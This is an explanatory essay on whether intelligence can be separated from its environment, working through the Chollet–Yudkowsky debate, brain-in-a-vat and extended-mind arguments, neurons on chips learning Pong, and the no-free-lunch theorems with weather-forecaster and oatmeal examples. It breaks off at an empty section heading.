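# Can intelligence be separated from its environment? The "brain in a vat" objection and the regularity between past and future

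## The "brain in a jar" objection and the terms needed to follow it

Researchers in artificial intelligence and philosophers of mind disagree about whether intelligence can be separated from its environment. Some hold that the ability to solve problems belongs to a brain or a computer program, and that someone could in principle measure and increase it there. Others hold that a brain or program is only ever good at some kinds of problems, in some body and surroundings, and that its intelligence has no clear meaning apart from these. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software library Keras, debated these opposing views in late 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

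In his essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", Chollet argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better AI, which would design a better one again, until machines far surpassed humans. His first objection was that believers in this idea picture a "brain in jar" whose intelligence could be raised without limit, whatever its situation. He held that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes the body, the surroundings, other people and a whole culture. "Intelligence is situational", he wrote, and "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He cited the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result, as proof of the second claim.

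Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He knew of no major technical writer in the field, including himself and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had claimed that problem-solving could go on independently of an environment. His own claim was that some systems work well in a great many environments, provided these have some order. His main example is the human brain. He argued that it copes even on the Moon because induction, drawing conclusions about the future from past experience, works there as it does on Earth. He granted that people would do badly in a universe where "the future bore no compactly describable relation to the past", but thought this had no bearing on what AI might do in the actual one.

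Other computer scientists responded to the essay around the same time. Scott Aaronson wrote in his blog post *Quickies* that it contained "some valuable critiques" but nothing close to a proof of impossibility. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side. Boaz Barak wrote on the blog *Windows on Theory* that he had expected to dislike the essay but agreed with parts of it, though not with the title. He accepted, for instance, that the individuals who changed history typically needed more than intelligence to do so.

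### The philosophers' vat

Chollet's jar is easy to confuse with a much better known philosophical thought experiment, in which a brain floats in a vat of nutrients while a supercomputer feeds its nerve endings the signals that a normal life would have produced. *Skepticism and Content Externalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the sceptic's argument. To know that you have a body, you must know that you are not just a brain in a vat. But your experience would be the same either way, so you cannot tell, and therefore you do not know that you have a body. Hilary Putnam replied in 1981 that words refer to things only through some causal connection with them. A brain that had always been in a vat would have no such connection with real brains and vats, so it could not think that it was in one. Critics, including Anthony Brueckner and Bob Hale, objected that versions of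 this argument assume what they set out to prove, since only someone outside a vat can use the premises in the required sense.

That debate is about knowledge, while Chollet's point is about ability. The brain in Putnam's vat does have an environment, the supercomputer, which gives it experiences as rich and orderly as those of ordinary life. The brain might be wrong about what rain is and still predict well when it will next seem to get wet. Chollet criticizes people who, as he sees it, ignore the environment altogether and expect to increase intelligence by working on the brain.

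### What depends on the answer

The dispute is about whether "more intelligent", when said of a machine, is like "taller" or like "better adapted". We can say that one person is taller than another without further information, but "better adapted" is incomplete until someone says to what. If "more intelligent" is like "taller", then a forecast of machines more intelligent than any human has a definite meaning as it stands, and a test score roughly measures one underlying quantity. If it is like "better adapted", the forecast is incomplete until it names a task or a range of tasks, and superiority in one range need not carry over to another.

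One of the positions in between is to give up the idea of a single scale of intelligence but keep the word "general". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper from February 2026, says that much discussion of AI progress assumes all intelligent beings fit, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. The paper opposes this assumption. Without the single scale, an excellent result on an IQ test no longer justifies conclusions about other kinds of ability, and a failure at something obvious does not by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

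The answer also affects what AI developers say they are trying to build. Many of them name artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the goal, usually meaning a system that matches people at most of what they can do. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Prize winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that the concept "makes absolutely no sense". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Two months later LeCun and three other researchers proposed dropping AGI as the field's guiding aim. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should instead pursue systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important people do, and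 that can also fill gaps where people have no skill. It proposes judging these systems by how fast they adapt to new tasks. It also argues that the dispute is about more than a word, because a wrong idea of generality hides how such systems could come about and pushes developers towards copying humans.

### The terms, with a weather forecaster as the example

An **agent** is anything that receives observations and chooses predictions or actions, such as a person who forecasts tomorrow's weather for a small town. A computer program that did the same job would also be an agent, whether or not it understood anything. The **environment** is everything outside the agent that determines what it observes and how well its choices turn out. For the forecaster, this is the atmosphere and the network of weather instruments, which provides few readings from mountains and oceans.

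There must also be a standard for doing well. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have the environment send the agent a reward with each observation, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The forecaster's reward might be a point for every forecast within four degrees Fahrenheit of the actual temperature, the margin American forecasters use to judge themselves. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and make no practical difference. They had surveyed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that practically all of them describe an individual dealing with an external environment or problem. Their own working definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", also includes the environment,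 even though it is meant to be as general as possible.

The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a matter of choice. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on agents that learn from reward, treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. By that rule, a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs lie outside the agent. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that a step that processes incoming data can often be treated as part of either the agent or the environment, and that the same mathematical analysis may give different guarantees for the same problem depending on the choice.

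A forecaster with a supercomputer model of the atmosphere will predict the weather far better than one with a barometer. Whether the first forecaster is a better agent, or an equal agent in a more helpful environment, depends on whether the supercomputer counts as part of the agent. Chollet leans towards a wide boundary, and wrote that human intelligence lies largely in civilisation and its tools rather than in the brain. Yudkowsky thinks it makes little practical difference whether we picture a computing system as one agent or a hundred, so long as its behaviour looks coherent and goal-directed from outside.

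Suppose the town has had seven sunny days in a row. "Tomorrow will be like today" fits this record, but so does "it is sunny for seven days and then it rains". The two rules give different forecasts for tomorrow, and the record gives no reason to prefer either, so a forecaster's preference must come from something else. **Inductive bias** is whatever makes a learner favour some predictions about unseen cases over others that fit the data equally well. "Bias" is not a criticism here, because a forecaster without any would have no reason to choose one forecast over another.

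Meteorologists call the first of those rules persistence and often judge the skill of other methods against it, according to the Glossary of Meteorology's entry *persistence forecast*. Eastern Illinois University's teaching page *Weather Forecasting* recommends it for summers in southern California, where one day is much like the next, but warns that it usually fails when conditions change a good deal from day to day. Another simple method, with a different bias, forecasts the fourth of July in New York by averaging the records for every past fourth of July, ignoring the weather on the third. It works in a typical year but can fail badly in an unusual one.

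A **prior** is an inductive bias written as probabilities, which the learner assigns before seeing any data. Suppose two forecasters arrive in the town and each considers two hypotheses. The "sticky" hypothesis is that each day, wet or dry, repeats the day before with probability 0.8. The coin hypothesis is that each day is an independent toss of a fair coin. Ann gives the two equal probability. Ben, who has lived somewhere with very changeable weather, gives the sticky one only 1 per cent. Over the next ten days, the weather repeats in eight of the nine pairs of neighbouring days. Given the first day's weather, the probability of this record is 0.8⁸ × 0.2, or about 0.034, under the sticky hypothesis and 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, under the coin hypothesis. The evidence therefore favours stickiness by about 17 to 1, and each forecaster multiplies their starting odds by that factor. Ann is now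 about 94 per cent sure that the weather is sticky, and Ben about 15 per cent. Ann puts the chance that tomorrow repeats today at 78 per cent, and Ben puts it at 54 per cent.

Neither has made a mistake, as they have the same data and have reasoned in the same way. They disagree because they started with different probabilities for the hypotheses. If repeats continue at the same rate for 28 days in all, the gap nearly closes, with Ann's figure at 80 per cent and Ben's at 79. If Ben had started by giving the sticky hypothesis zero probability, his figure would have stayed at 50 per cent however often the weather repeated.

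### The two positions

A sceptic in Chollet's line would say that someone who succeeds in San Diego by predicting more of the same is good at San Diego, and that calling them "good at forecasting" adds nothing. Every learner has some bias, and every bias suits some surroundings better than others. Chollet argued that this is also true of the human brain, which has built-in expectations about having a human body, needs a human upbringing to develop, and has an intelligence "specialized in the problem of being human". He concluded that tuning the brain alone cannot raise intelligence without limit, just as a faster conveyor belt does not by itself raise a factory's output. In his view, the mind, its senses and its surroundings have to develop together.

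Goldfeder and colleagues also object that people reason in a circle when they define generality by what humans can do and then admire humans for having it. For example, Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, but he loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. He seems good at chess because people compare him with other humans, who are bad at it. On this account, humans feel general because they cannot perceive the tasks they are unable to do.

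The opposing argument starts from forecasters like Ann and Ben. Neither knew the local climate on arrival, and both learned it from the record. The same method would have worked in a town with different weather patterns, provided their priors had allowed for those patterns. Yudkowsky accepted as a mathematical truth that a learner with a broad prior needs some experience to become competent at a specific problem. He disputed the step from "some" to "a lot", because the mathematics doesn't determine whether a capable learner needs three days or three decades. He called one method more general than another if it does well in a broader range of the environments that the real world is likely to produce. He did not call humans "absolutely general", and he cared little about the word. Humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses do not, and he wrote "call it what you like" for anyone unwilling to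 describe that difference as a gap in intelligence.

Hassabis defended the word itself. He charged LeCun with confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which in Legg and Hutter's sense means the ability to do well across all computable environments, those a computer program could in principle simulate. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns from, but held that brains, like today's large AI models, have an architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. On chess, he was impressed that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather had invented the game at all. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that they had not confused the two kinds of intelligence and were denying that humans have either. They wrote that real people, unlike an idealised brain with unlimited resources, have finite memory, time and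 attention, and handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

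## Four things that "inseparable from its environment" can mean

People who say that intelligence is inseparable from its environment may be making any of four claims. Chollet makes all four in his essay, and in one sentence he ties intelligence to particular senses and limbs and to a particular environment, upbringing and problem. Evidence for one claim is often not evidence for another, so each needs its own name.

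- The **performance claim** is that how well an agent does depends on its environment as well as on the agent. The same agent can do well in one environment and badly in another.
- The **formation claim** is that an ability develops only in an agent that has had a suitable body, upbringing or culture.
- The **constitution claim** is that an agent's body, tools and surroundings can be parts of its mind, and not just things that its mind uses.
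- The **measurement claim** is that no ranking of agents by intelligence exists until someone has chosen a set of environments and decided how much each one counts.

The constitution claim is the strongest, and it does not follow from any of the others. A forecaster does better in San Diego than in a town with changeable weather, but San Diego's climate is not part of the forecaster's mind. A woman who can read only because a teacher taught her can still read after the teacher dies. Who wins a decathlon depends on which events the organisers include and how they score them, but the points table is not part of the athlete.

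### An ant on a beach

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a famous illustration of how much behaviour owes to surroundings. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (first published in 1969), he describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a steep dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Someone who saw only a drawing of its path might take it for a skier's track on a rocky slope. Simon argued that the complexity of the path comes from the beach. The ant knows roughly where home is and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Another small creature with the same home might follow much the same path, and so might a simple machine of the same size with a few rules for slopes and obstacles. Simon then hypothesised that a thinking person is also quite simple, and that most of the apparent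 complexity of human behaviour comes from the environment.

The ant supports the performance claim, and it is a good reason not to give an agent credit for everything it does. But it does not show that all agents would do equally well on the beach. A clockwork toy that could only walk straight ahead would stop at the first pebble. Simon noted that the ant is easy to trap into long detours because it cannot see far ahead. A creature with better eyesight would avoid many of those detours, on this beach and on most others. The same few rules also get the ant home across new beaches of many shapes, and in that respect it is a better example for Yudkowsky than for Chollet.

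Three simple forecasters show how much the performance claim leaves open. Suppose that in one town each day's weather, wet or dry, repeats the day before 80 per cent of the time. In another town it repeats 50 per cent of the time, and in another 20 per cent. One forecaster always says that tomorrow will be like today. Another always forecasts a change. The last one counts repeats and changes for a hundred days and from then on always forecasts whichever was more common. After those hundred days, they can expect these percentages of correct forecasts:

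| Forecaster | Weather repeats 80% of the time | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "same as today" | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Always "a change" | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Counts for a hundred days first | 80 | 50 | 80 |

Every forecaster's score depends on the town, as the performance claim requires, but the forecaster who keeps count does at least as well as the other two in every town. So someone can accept that performance always depends on the environment and still think that one agent beats another in nearly every environment.

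The same table helps make the measurement claim precise. To decide whether "same as today" or "a change" is the better rule overall, we have to choose how much weight to give each town. The forecaster who counts ranks above both whatever weights we choose, but this depends on having picked these three towns. In a fourth town, the weather might alternate between wet and dry for a hundred days and then settle into very long spells. The forecaster who counts would then keep predicting a change every day and nearly always be wrong, while "same as today" would nearly always be right. Anyone who designs a formal measure of intelligence has to decide how much weight to give such a town.

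### A gifted child without language

Chollet's evidence for the formation claim was mostly about children. He wrote that a clever human who grew up in the jungle would be no more than "a hairless ape", and that feral children cannot acquire language or human behaviour after they return to society. He admitted that the evidence was relatively scarce.

Suppose twin girls have the same exceptional gift for learning, but one grows up in a family that talks and reads to her, while the other survives alone in a forest. At twenty, only the first can do algebra, and the second may no longer be able to learn it. We would expect this from the formation claim, but "gifted" still has a meaning, because it describes how either girl would do compared with other children who had the same upbringing. The first twin's ability also no longer depends on the family that made it possible, since she could still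 do algebra alone on an island.

In MIRI's reply to the essay, Yudkowsky answered that such cases show what humans need, not what every mind needs. He compared language with sight. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what we see, does not develop well in a child who gets no visual input, but this does not mean that it starts as a blank slate and gets everything it needs from light. Nearly all children grow up with light, so evolution had no reason to produce a visual system that could develop without it. Yudkowsky thought that if a tenth of our ancestors' children had grown up in total darkness, we would very probably have evolved such a system. The retina might, for example, have sent the brain simple made-up shapes to practise on. Children have also always grown up around other people, so human development may depend on other people for things that genes could have supplied.

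This is a reasonable explanation of why we cannot infer from feral children how much of intelligence comes from culture, but it is speculation about what evolution would have done, and nobody can check it. Yudkowsky had better evidence from the board game Go. Human masters learn from a huge record of past games and from strong opponents, and he doubted that even the most talented person could reinvent its strategy alone and then beat a professional. The program AlphaGo started with human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had none and was far better than any human after three days of playing against itself.

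An agent can therefore learn Go without human culture, but AlphaGo Zero still needed to practise on a simulated board with fixed rules and a clear winner. This is consistent with the weak version of the formation claim, that abilities need some suitable experience. It is a counterexample to the stronger version, that all abilities need the kind of upbringing humans get, though that may still be true of skills that are harder to practise in a simulation.

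### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for the constitution claim is in *The extended mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. According to a footnote, their names appear in order of how strongly they believe the paper's main thesis.

Clark and Chalmers began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape by pressing a button or imagine it turned. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select it, and about 1,000 milliseconds to imagine. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to position it. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a future player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. If we count the implant's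 work as part of the player's thinking, they argued, we should count the button's work too. The only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull, and the dispute is about whether that matters.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about it too, remembers the address and walks there. We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers held that we should say the same about Otto before he opened the notebook. They added a twin whose body is physically identical to Otto's, but whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street, so he walks there instead. On their account, the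 two men have different beliefs although their brains are the same.

Clark and Chalmers thought that something a person consults is part of the person's mind only under certain conditions. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without checking it when it might be relevant, can get at the information easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote it down because he had consciously accepted it. They were less sure that the last condition was necessary. Even so, the philosopher Brie Gertler treats their argument about beliefs as more contentious than their argument about processing, which might cover a calculator that someone always carries. Someone could accept what they say about Tetris but reject what they say about Otto.

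Clark and Chalmers also discussed an objection that bears directly on general intelligence. It suggests that real thinking may be only what a person can bring to any task, whatever the surroundings, and that notebooks and buttons are removable extras. They accepted that there was "something to this objection", and that the portable resources of the brain, or of the brain and body, are interesting in their own right. But they replied that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when needed. Brains also lose some of their abilities temporarily, in sleep or drunkenness, and a calculator that people always carried would be reliable enough.

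When we ask how an agent would manage somewhere new, we are asking about its portable abilities. We can count the notebook as part of Otto or as a helpful feature of his surroundings, as with the weather forecaster's supercomputer, and either way we can compare him with Inga in different cities. Otto's twin goes to the wrong street on either description. The constitution claim affects which things we compare, but we can still compare them.

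Simon preferred to count memory as part of the environment to which a person adapts, because people store so much learned information. On his view, Inga's memory would be outside the mind, along with Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers put both inside it, but the choice of boundary doesn't change where Otto and Inga walk.

### What a working vat would need

Chollet's "brain in jar" was a figure of speech, but some philosophers have asked what a real one would require. In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett (1991) distrusted the usual assumption that the vat is "possible in principle", pointing out that a stainless-steel ladder to the Moon is also possible in principle. He imagined scientists who wake a brain in a vat and try to convince it that it still has a body. The early steps are fairly easy. The scientists feed music into the nerves from the ears, then add the feeling of warmth and sand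 against the back. The victim concludes that he is lying on a beach, blind and paralysed.

Once the scientists let the brain seem to wiggle a finger in the sand, they must either calculate the right sensation at once or prepare one in advance for every movement it might make, because how the sand feels depends on how the finger moves. Dennett thought the calculation would be too much for even the fastest computer. Preparing the sensations would also fail, because each movement leads to many possible next ones, and there would soon be too many sensations to store. The only practical solution he could see was the one used in realistic flight simulators, which put the pilot in a real cockpit and move it with hydraulic lifters. The scientists would have to give the brain a real world to explore, even if it was a tiny one made of plaster.

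The storage problem is as bad now as it was in 1991, since the number of possible sequences of movements grows exponentially with their length. The calculation problem is less clear-cut. A simulator has to work out only the movement the victim actually makes, and how hard that is depends on how closely he can inspect the result. Dennett's example of a coin that a sceptic can scratch, ring and taste sets a very high standard, because the scientists want to fool someone completely. A brain can be given a problem without being fooled. It only needs inputs that depend on its outputs in some orderly way, which a video game can supply.

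*Embodiment or Envatment?* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2010) starts with the more basic problem of keeping the brain alive. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body gets from oxygen. Each part needs more blood when it is more active. The brain also helps control its own glucose supply by causing the adrenal glands to release hormones that raise blood glucose. A vat would therefore have to respond to the brain from moment to moment, and the brain would have to help regulate the vat. The artificial senses would be just as demanding, since a device connected to the optic nerve would have to change its signals with every eye movement the brain ordered, without upsetting the life support.

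They concluded that any working vat would be a substitute body, at least as complex as a living one in how it regulates itself and connects sensation with movement. The brain would use it to sense and act on an outside world. Thompson and Cosmelli later specified, in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011), that this body's sense organs and limbs would have to be "real (synthetic, not virtual)". They offered all this as the default assumption for others to try to refute, not as a proof.

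Thompson and Cosmelli's argument is about consciousness. They opposed the view, which they took from the philosopher Ned Block, that the body affects experience only by affecting the brain, and that the right brain activity would produce the experience by itself. They answered that we cannot take away the body and keep the brain's activity the same, so we have no good reason to think that the body merely causes experience without being part of it. They compared a brain without a body to a stomach without one, which would not be digesting anything even if it went through all its usual internal states.

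A brain without glucose will not solve equations either, so the facts about physiology support the performance claim for any living brain. The comparison with the stomach applies less well to problem solving. It is hard to know whether a brain in a vat has experiences, but we can check whether it has found a correct proof, and the proof would be correct wherever the brain was. Clark and Chalmers allowed that experiences might depend only on what is inside the head while other mental processes extend beyond it, so a view about where consciousness is located does not settle where problem solving is located.

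The philosopher Mog Stapleton argues in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment* that the body matters to both. On this view, living things are flexible because they use the physical details of their own bodies to find solutions that need much less computation. Artificial systems that are "cognitive in the way that we are" would also need something like an internal body. If this is right, engineers who ignore the body are giving up a way to get flexible behaviour with less computation. The argument leaves open whether a system that works differently could get the same results with more computation.

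### Putting another brain in the same vat

Someone who thinks brains can be compared can accept that a working vat would be a body in a world. The brain would still be one part of that system, and we could in principle replace it with another and see which did better.

Dennett (1978) had already imagined such a replacement in his philosophical short story *Where Am I?* The narrator's brain sits in a vat in Houston and controls his body by radio. Technicians have also built a computer copy of the brain, and a switch sets which one controls the body. The narrator can flip the switch in the middle of a sentence without noticing a difference. If the two brains were not copies of each other, we could use the switch to give each of them the same body and the same day's work.

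Thompson and Cosmelli reply that a brain and its body regulate each other so closely that we cannot "unplug" one and leave it unchanged. Even identical inputs would not keep two copies of a brain in the same state, because the brain's own activity magnifies tiny differences. The two brains in Dennett's story also end up in different states, and one spends two weeks helpless in a body that the other controls.

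However, the thought experiment that Cosmelli and Thompson criticize keeps the brain the same and changes its surroundings to see whether experience stays the same. To compare two brains' intelligence, we instead keep the task the same and change the brain, and the two brains' internal states do not have to match. Their argument does show that this comparison might be unfair. They cite research on how muscle twitches during sleep help fit the spinal cord's nerve connections to a particular body. A brain in a stranger's body would start at a disadvantage, so a fair test would give it time to adjust or use a body that was new to both brains.

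A crude version of that test now exists. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew human and mouse brain cells on chips and connected them to a simplified version of Pong, a video game where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that depended on the ball's position, and the cells' activity in other areas of the chip moved the paddle up or down. After each miss the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and after each hit they received a short, regular burst. "Sentience" in the title means only that the cells respond adaptively to sensory input, so the experiment does not test Cosmelli and Thompson's view of consciousness.

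Both kinds of cells kept the ball in play for longer in the last fifteen minutes of a session than in the first five. Neither the chips without cells nor a simulated player that moved at random improved. The human cells began worse than both the mouse cells and the chips without cells, but finished slightly ahead of both. Here the environment stayed the same while the brain tissue changed. Earlier pilot studies kept the types of cells the same but gave them more information about the ball, and the rallies became longer. That fits the performance claim, although the researchers also changed how the cells' activity controlled the paddle.

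These cells learned without anything like the substitute body that Cosmelli and Thompson describe. But they were a thin layer of tissue in a dish of nutrients, so they tell us little about what a whole human brain would need. They did need some kind of world, since feedback about the results of their activity led them to improve.

Three years later, some of the same researchers compared the cells with software in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi et al., 2025). They gave three standard learning algorithms 70 rounds of a simplified Pong, because the cells got through about 69 in a twenty-minute session. The cells did better on several measures of play. With more rounds, the algorithms might have overtaken the cells, because algorithms of this general type have beaten human experts at many video games, usually after a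 great deal of practice. The researchers had to decide what would count as the same test before they could rank the cells and the algorithms, as we would expect if the measurement claim is right.

### What Chollet needs and what Yudkowsky grants

Chollet made all four claims, but his conclusions do not need all of them. The performance claim does little to support his conclusions, because Yudkowsky accepts it. Yudkowsky replied that it is equally true of mice and chimpanzees, and that humans are still much smarter than either.

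Chollet does not need the constitution claim either. Yudkowsky did not dispute that human intelligence lies largely in our tools, but asked why this should slow down an AI that has a fast, continuous connection to its own tools. If tools are part of the mind, an AI that improves its tools also improves its mind.

To conclude that better brains alone cannot raise intelligence without limit, Chollet needs a strong version of the formation claim. Yudkowsky grants that abilities require some suitable experience. Chollet also needs suitable surroundings to be so scarce, or so slow to build, that a better brain would soon run out of things to learn from them.

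Chollet needs a strong version of the measurement claim to support his statement that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky in effect grants the weak version, since he calls one method more general than another only relative to the environments that the real world is likely to produce. He also agrees that no method does better than the others on average if every possible sequence of events is equally likely. Chollet must also show either that no choice of environments is better than any other or that the sensible choices lead to conflicting rankings. In the forecaster example, he would have to argue that the town whose weather pattern changes after a hundred days deserves as much weight as the towns where the pattern lasts. The argument he gave was the no-free-lunch theorem, which is about averages that give every possible problem the same weight.

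## The no-free-lunch theorems and the argument against general intelligence

The no-free-lunch theorems are a family of mathematical results about learning and search. In the best-known version, every learning method makes the same number of mistakes on average if all possible problems count equally. David Wolpert published early versions in 1992, and Cullen Schaffer followed in 1994 with a result he called a conservation law for generalisation performance. Wolpert credited the phrase "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler. In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready extended the results to search, which means looking for the best of many options by trying them one at a time. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes the first theorems as a formal version of doubts about induction that go back at least to David Hume.

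Chollet thought the theorem proved that there is no general intelligence. The theorem is correct, and its simplest case takes only a few lines to prove. The dispute is about whether his conclusion follows from it.

### Three bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning. Before eating, he predicts whether it will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls tasted. Over three days there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. A prediction method specifies a guess for each of seven situations: before the first bowl, after each of the two possible outcomes of the first day, and after each of the four possible outcomes of the first two days. With two possible guesses in each situation, there are 2⁷ = 128 methods.

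For any of the 128 methods, we can note each morning whether its guess was right or wrong. If we know the method, we can work out the whole history from this record. For example, if the method first guessed "tasty" and was wrong, the first bowl was bad. We then know what the method guessed next, so we can work out the second bowl in the same way, and then the third. The eight histories therefore produce eight different records, which are all the possible sequences of three rights and wrongs. So every method has an error of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in the last, and its average error is 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

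Here are the results for two of the methods, "same as yesterday" and "opposite of yesterday". Both guess "tasty" on the first morning. T stands for a tasty bowl and N for one that is not.

| History | Mistakes by "same as yesterday" | Mistakes by "opposite of yesterday" | Even weights | Weights if each day matches the last with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 | 12.5% | 40.5% |
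| TTN | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| TNT | 2 | 0 | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| TNN | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| NTT | 2 | 2 | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| NTN | 3 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| NNN | 1 | 3 | 12.5% | 40.5% |

With even weights, both methods average 1.5 mistakes in three days. Now suppose that the cook tends to repeat himself, so that each bowl matches the last with probability 0.9. If we multiply the mistakes in each row by the weight in the last column and add the results, "same as yesterday" averages 0.7 mistakes (wrong 23 per cent of the time) and "opposite of yesterday" averages 2.3 (77 per cent). Only the weights on the possible histories have changed. If the cook repeated himself with probability 0.1 instead, the two averages would swap.

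### Wolpert's general result

The same counting works when a learner has to sort things into classes. In another of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's examples, a bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A learner who has tried six kinds has to predict which of two classes each of the other two belongs to, so there are four possible outcomes. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds in one outcome, right about only one kind in two outcomes, and wrong about both in the fourth. The average error is again 1/2, regardless of what the learner found when it tried the first six kinds.

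A larger problem shows how many rules can fit the same data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. We see that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and we have to guess what it does to 0. Most people would say 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers. One of them takes a number x, adds (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), and keeps the remainder after division by 19. The added term is zero for all three numbers we have seen, so this rule fits the observations, but it turns 0 into 9. Our preference for the rule that leaves every number unchanged is an inductive bias that did not come from these three observations.

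Wolpert's version covers any finite number of cases and allows for chance. It counts only cases that the learner has not seen, since otherwise a learner could improve its score by memorising. He also gives a formula for the probability that a method performs at a given level when some problems are more likely than others. For each problem, the formula multiplies the probability that the problem comes up by the probability that the method performs at that level on it, then adds the products.

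Mathematicians call a sum of this kind an inner product of two lists. Here, one list contains only what matters about the method, and the other only what matters about the world. We did a similar calculation for the breakfasts when we combined a column of mistakes with a column of weights. Wolpert says a method performs well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. When all problems are equally likely, no method is better aligned than another, because every method's list adds up to the same total.

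Wolpert gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. He presumes that the thousands of person-years researchers have spent on it have produced methods suited to the kinds of routes they care about. But if every conceivable search problem counts equally, a method that looks for a low point by heading downhill does no better than one that heads uphill.

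### Choosing the method with the worst record

Wolpert applies the theorem to how scientists choose between methods. In cross-validation, a scientist sets aside part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and picks the method that best predicts the part set aside. Wolpert imagines a second scientist who has the same data and methods but picks the method that predicts worst, which he calls anti-cross-validation. Each scientist's procedure is a fixed way of getting from data to predictions, so it is itself a learning method and the theorem applies to it. The two scientists therefore do equally well on average when all problems are weighted equally.

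The three towns from the weather example show how odd the second scientist's successes must be. After a hundred days of records, both scientists choose between "same as today" and "a change". In the town where the weather repeats 80 per cent of the time, the first scientist chooses "same as today" and is right 80 per cent of the time, while the second chooses "a change" and is right 20 per cent of the time. In the town where it repeats 20 per cent of the time, they swap choices and get the same scores. In the town where it repeats half the time, both score 50 per cent. The second scientist wins only in places like the fourth town, where the weather alternates while she collects records and then settles into long spells. If every possible sequence of weather counts equally, there are enough such places to make up for all her losses. Wolpert admits that it is difficult to produce actual examples.

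He finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, and he thinks of testing theories on new data as more or less the scientific method. But he argues that the preference for cross-validation must depend on an assumption about which problems are likely, and that nobody has managed to state this assumption mathematically. Scientists argue about most other biases, such as a preference for smooth curves, but not about this one.

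Sterkenburg and Grünwald find the comparison misleading. Wolpert treats a learning method as something that needs only data, but they point out that many standard methods also need a model, which contains the user's assumptions, such as a prior or a set of hypotheses to consider. Ann and Ben, the two forecasters with different priors, used the same method with different models. Mathematicians can prove that some methods do about as well as possible given whatever model the user supplies, which is a reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite. The user still has to defend the model, but can do so with knowledge about weather or oatmeal, without a theory of the whole universe.

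One method can beat another more often than it loses, although people often summarise the theorem as ruling this out. The theorem guarantees only that wins and losses balance once we count their size. Compare "always tasty" with a method that differs only after a tasty first bowl, when it predicts a bad one and, if that is right, predicts another bad one. "Always tasty" makes one fewer mistake in two of the eight histories (TTT and TTN), two more mistakes in one (TNN), and the same number in the other five. Both methods have an average error of 1/2, but "always tasty" wins twice as often. Wolpert speculates that differences of this kind might eventually provide a reason to use cross-validation.

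### Chollet's argument step by step

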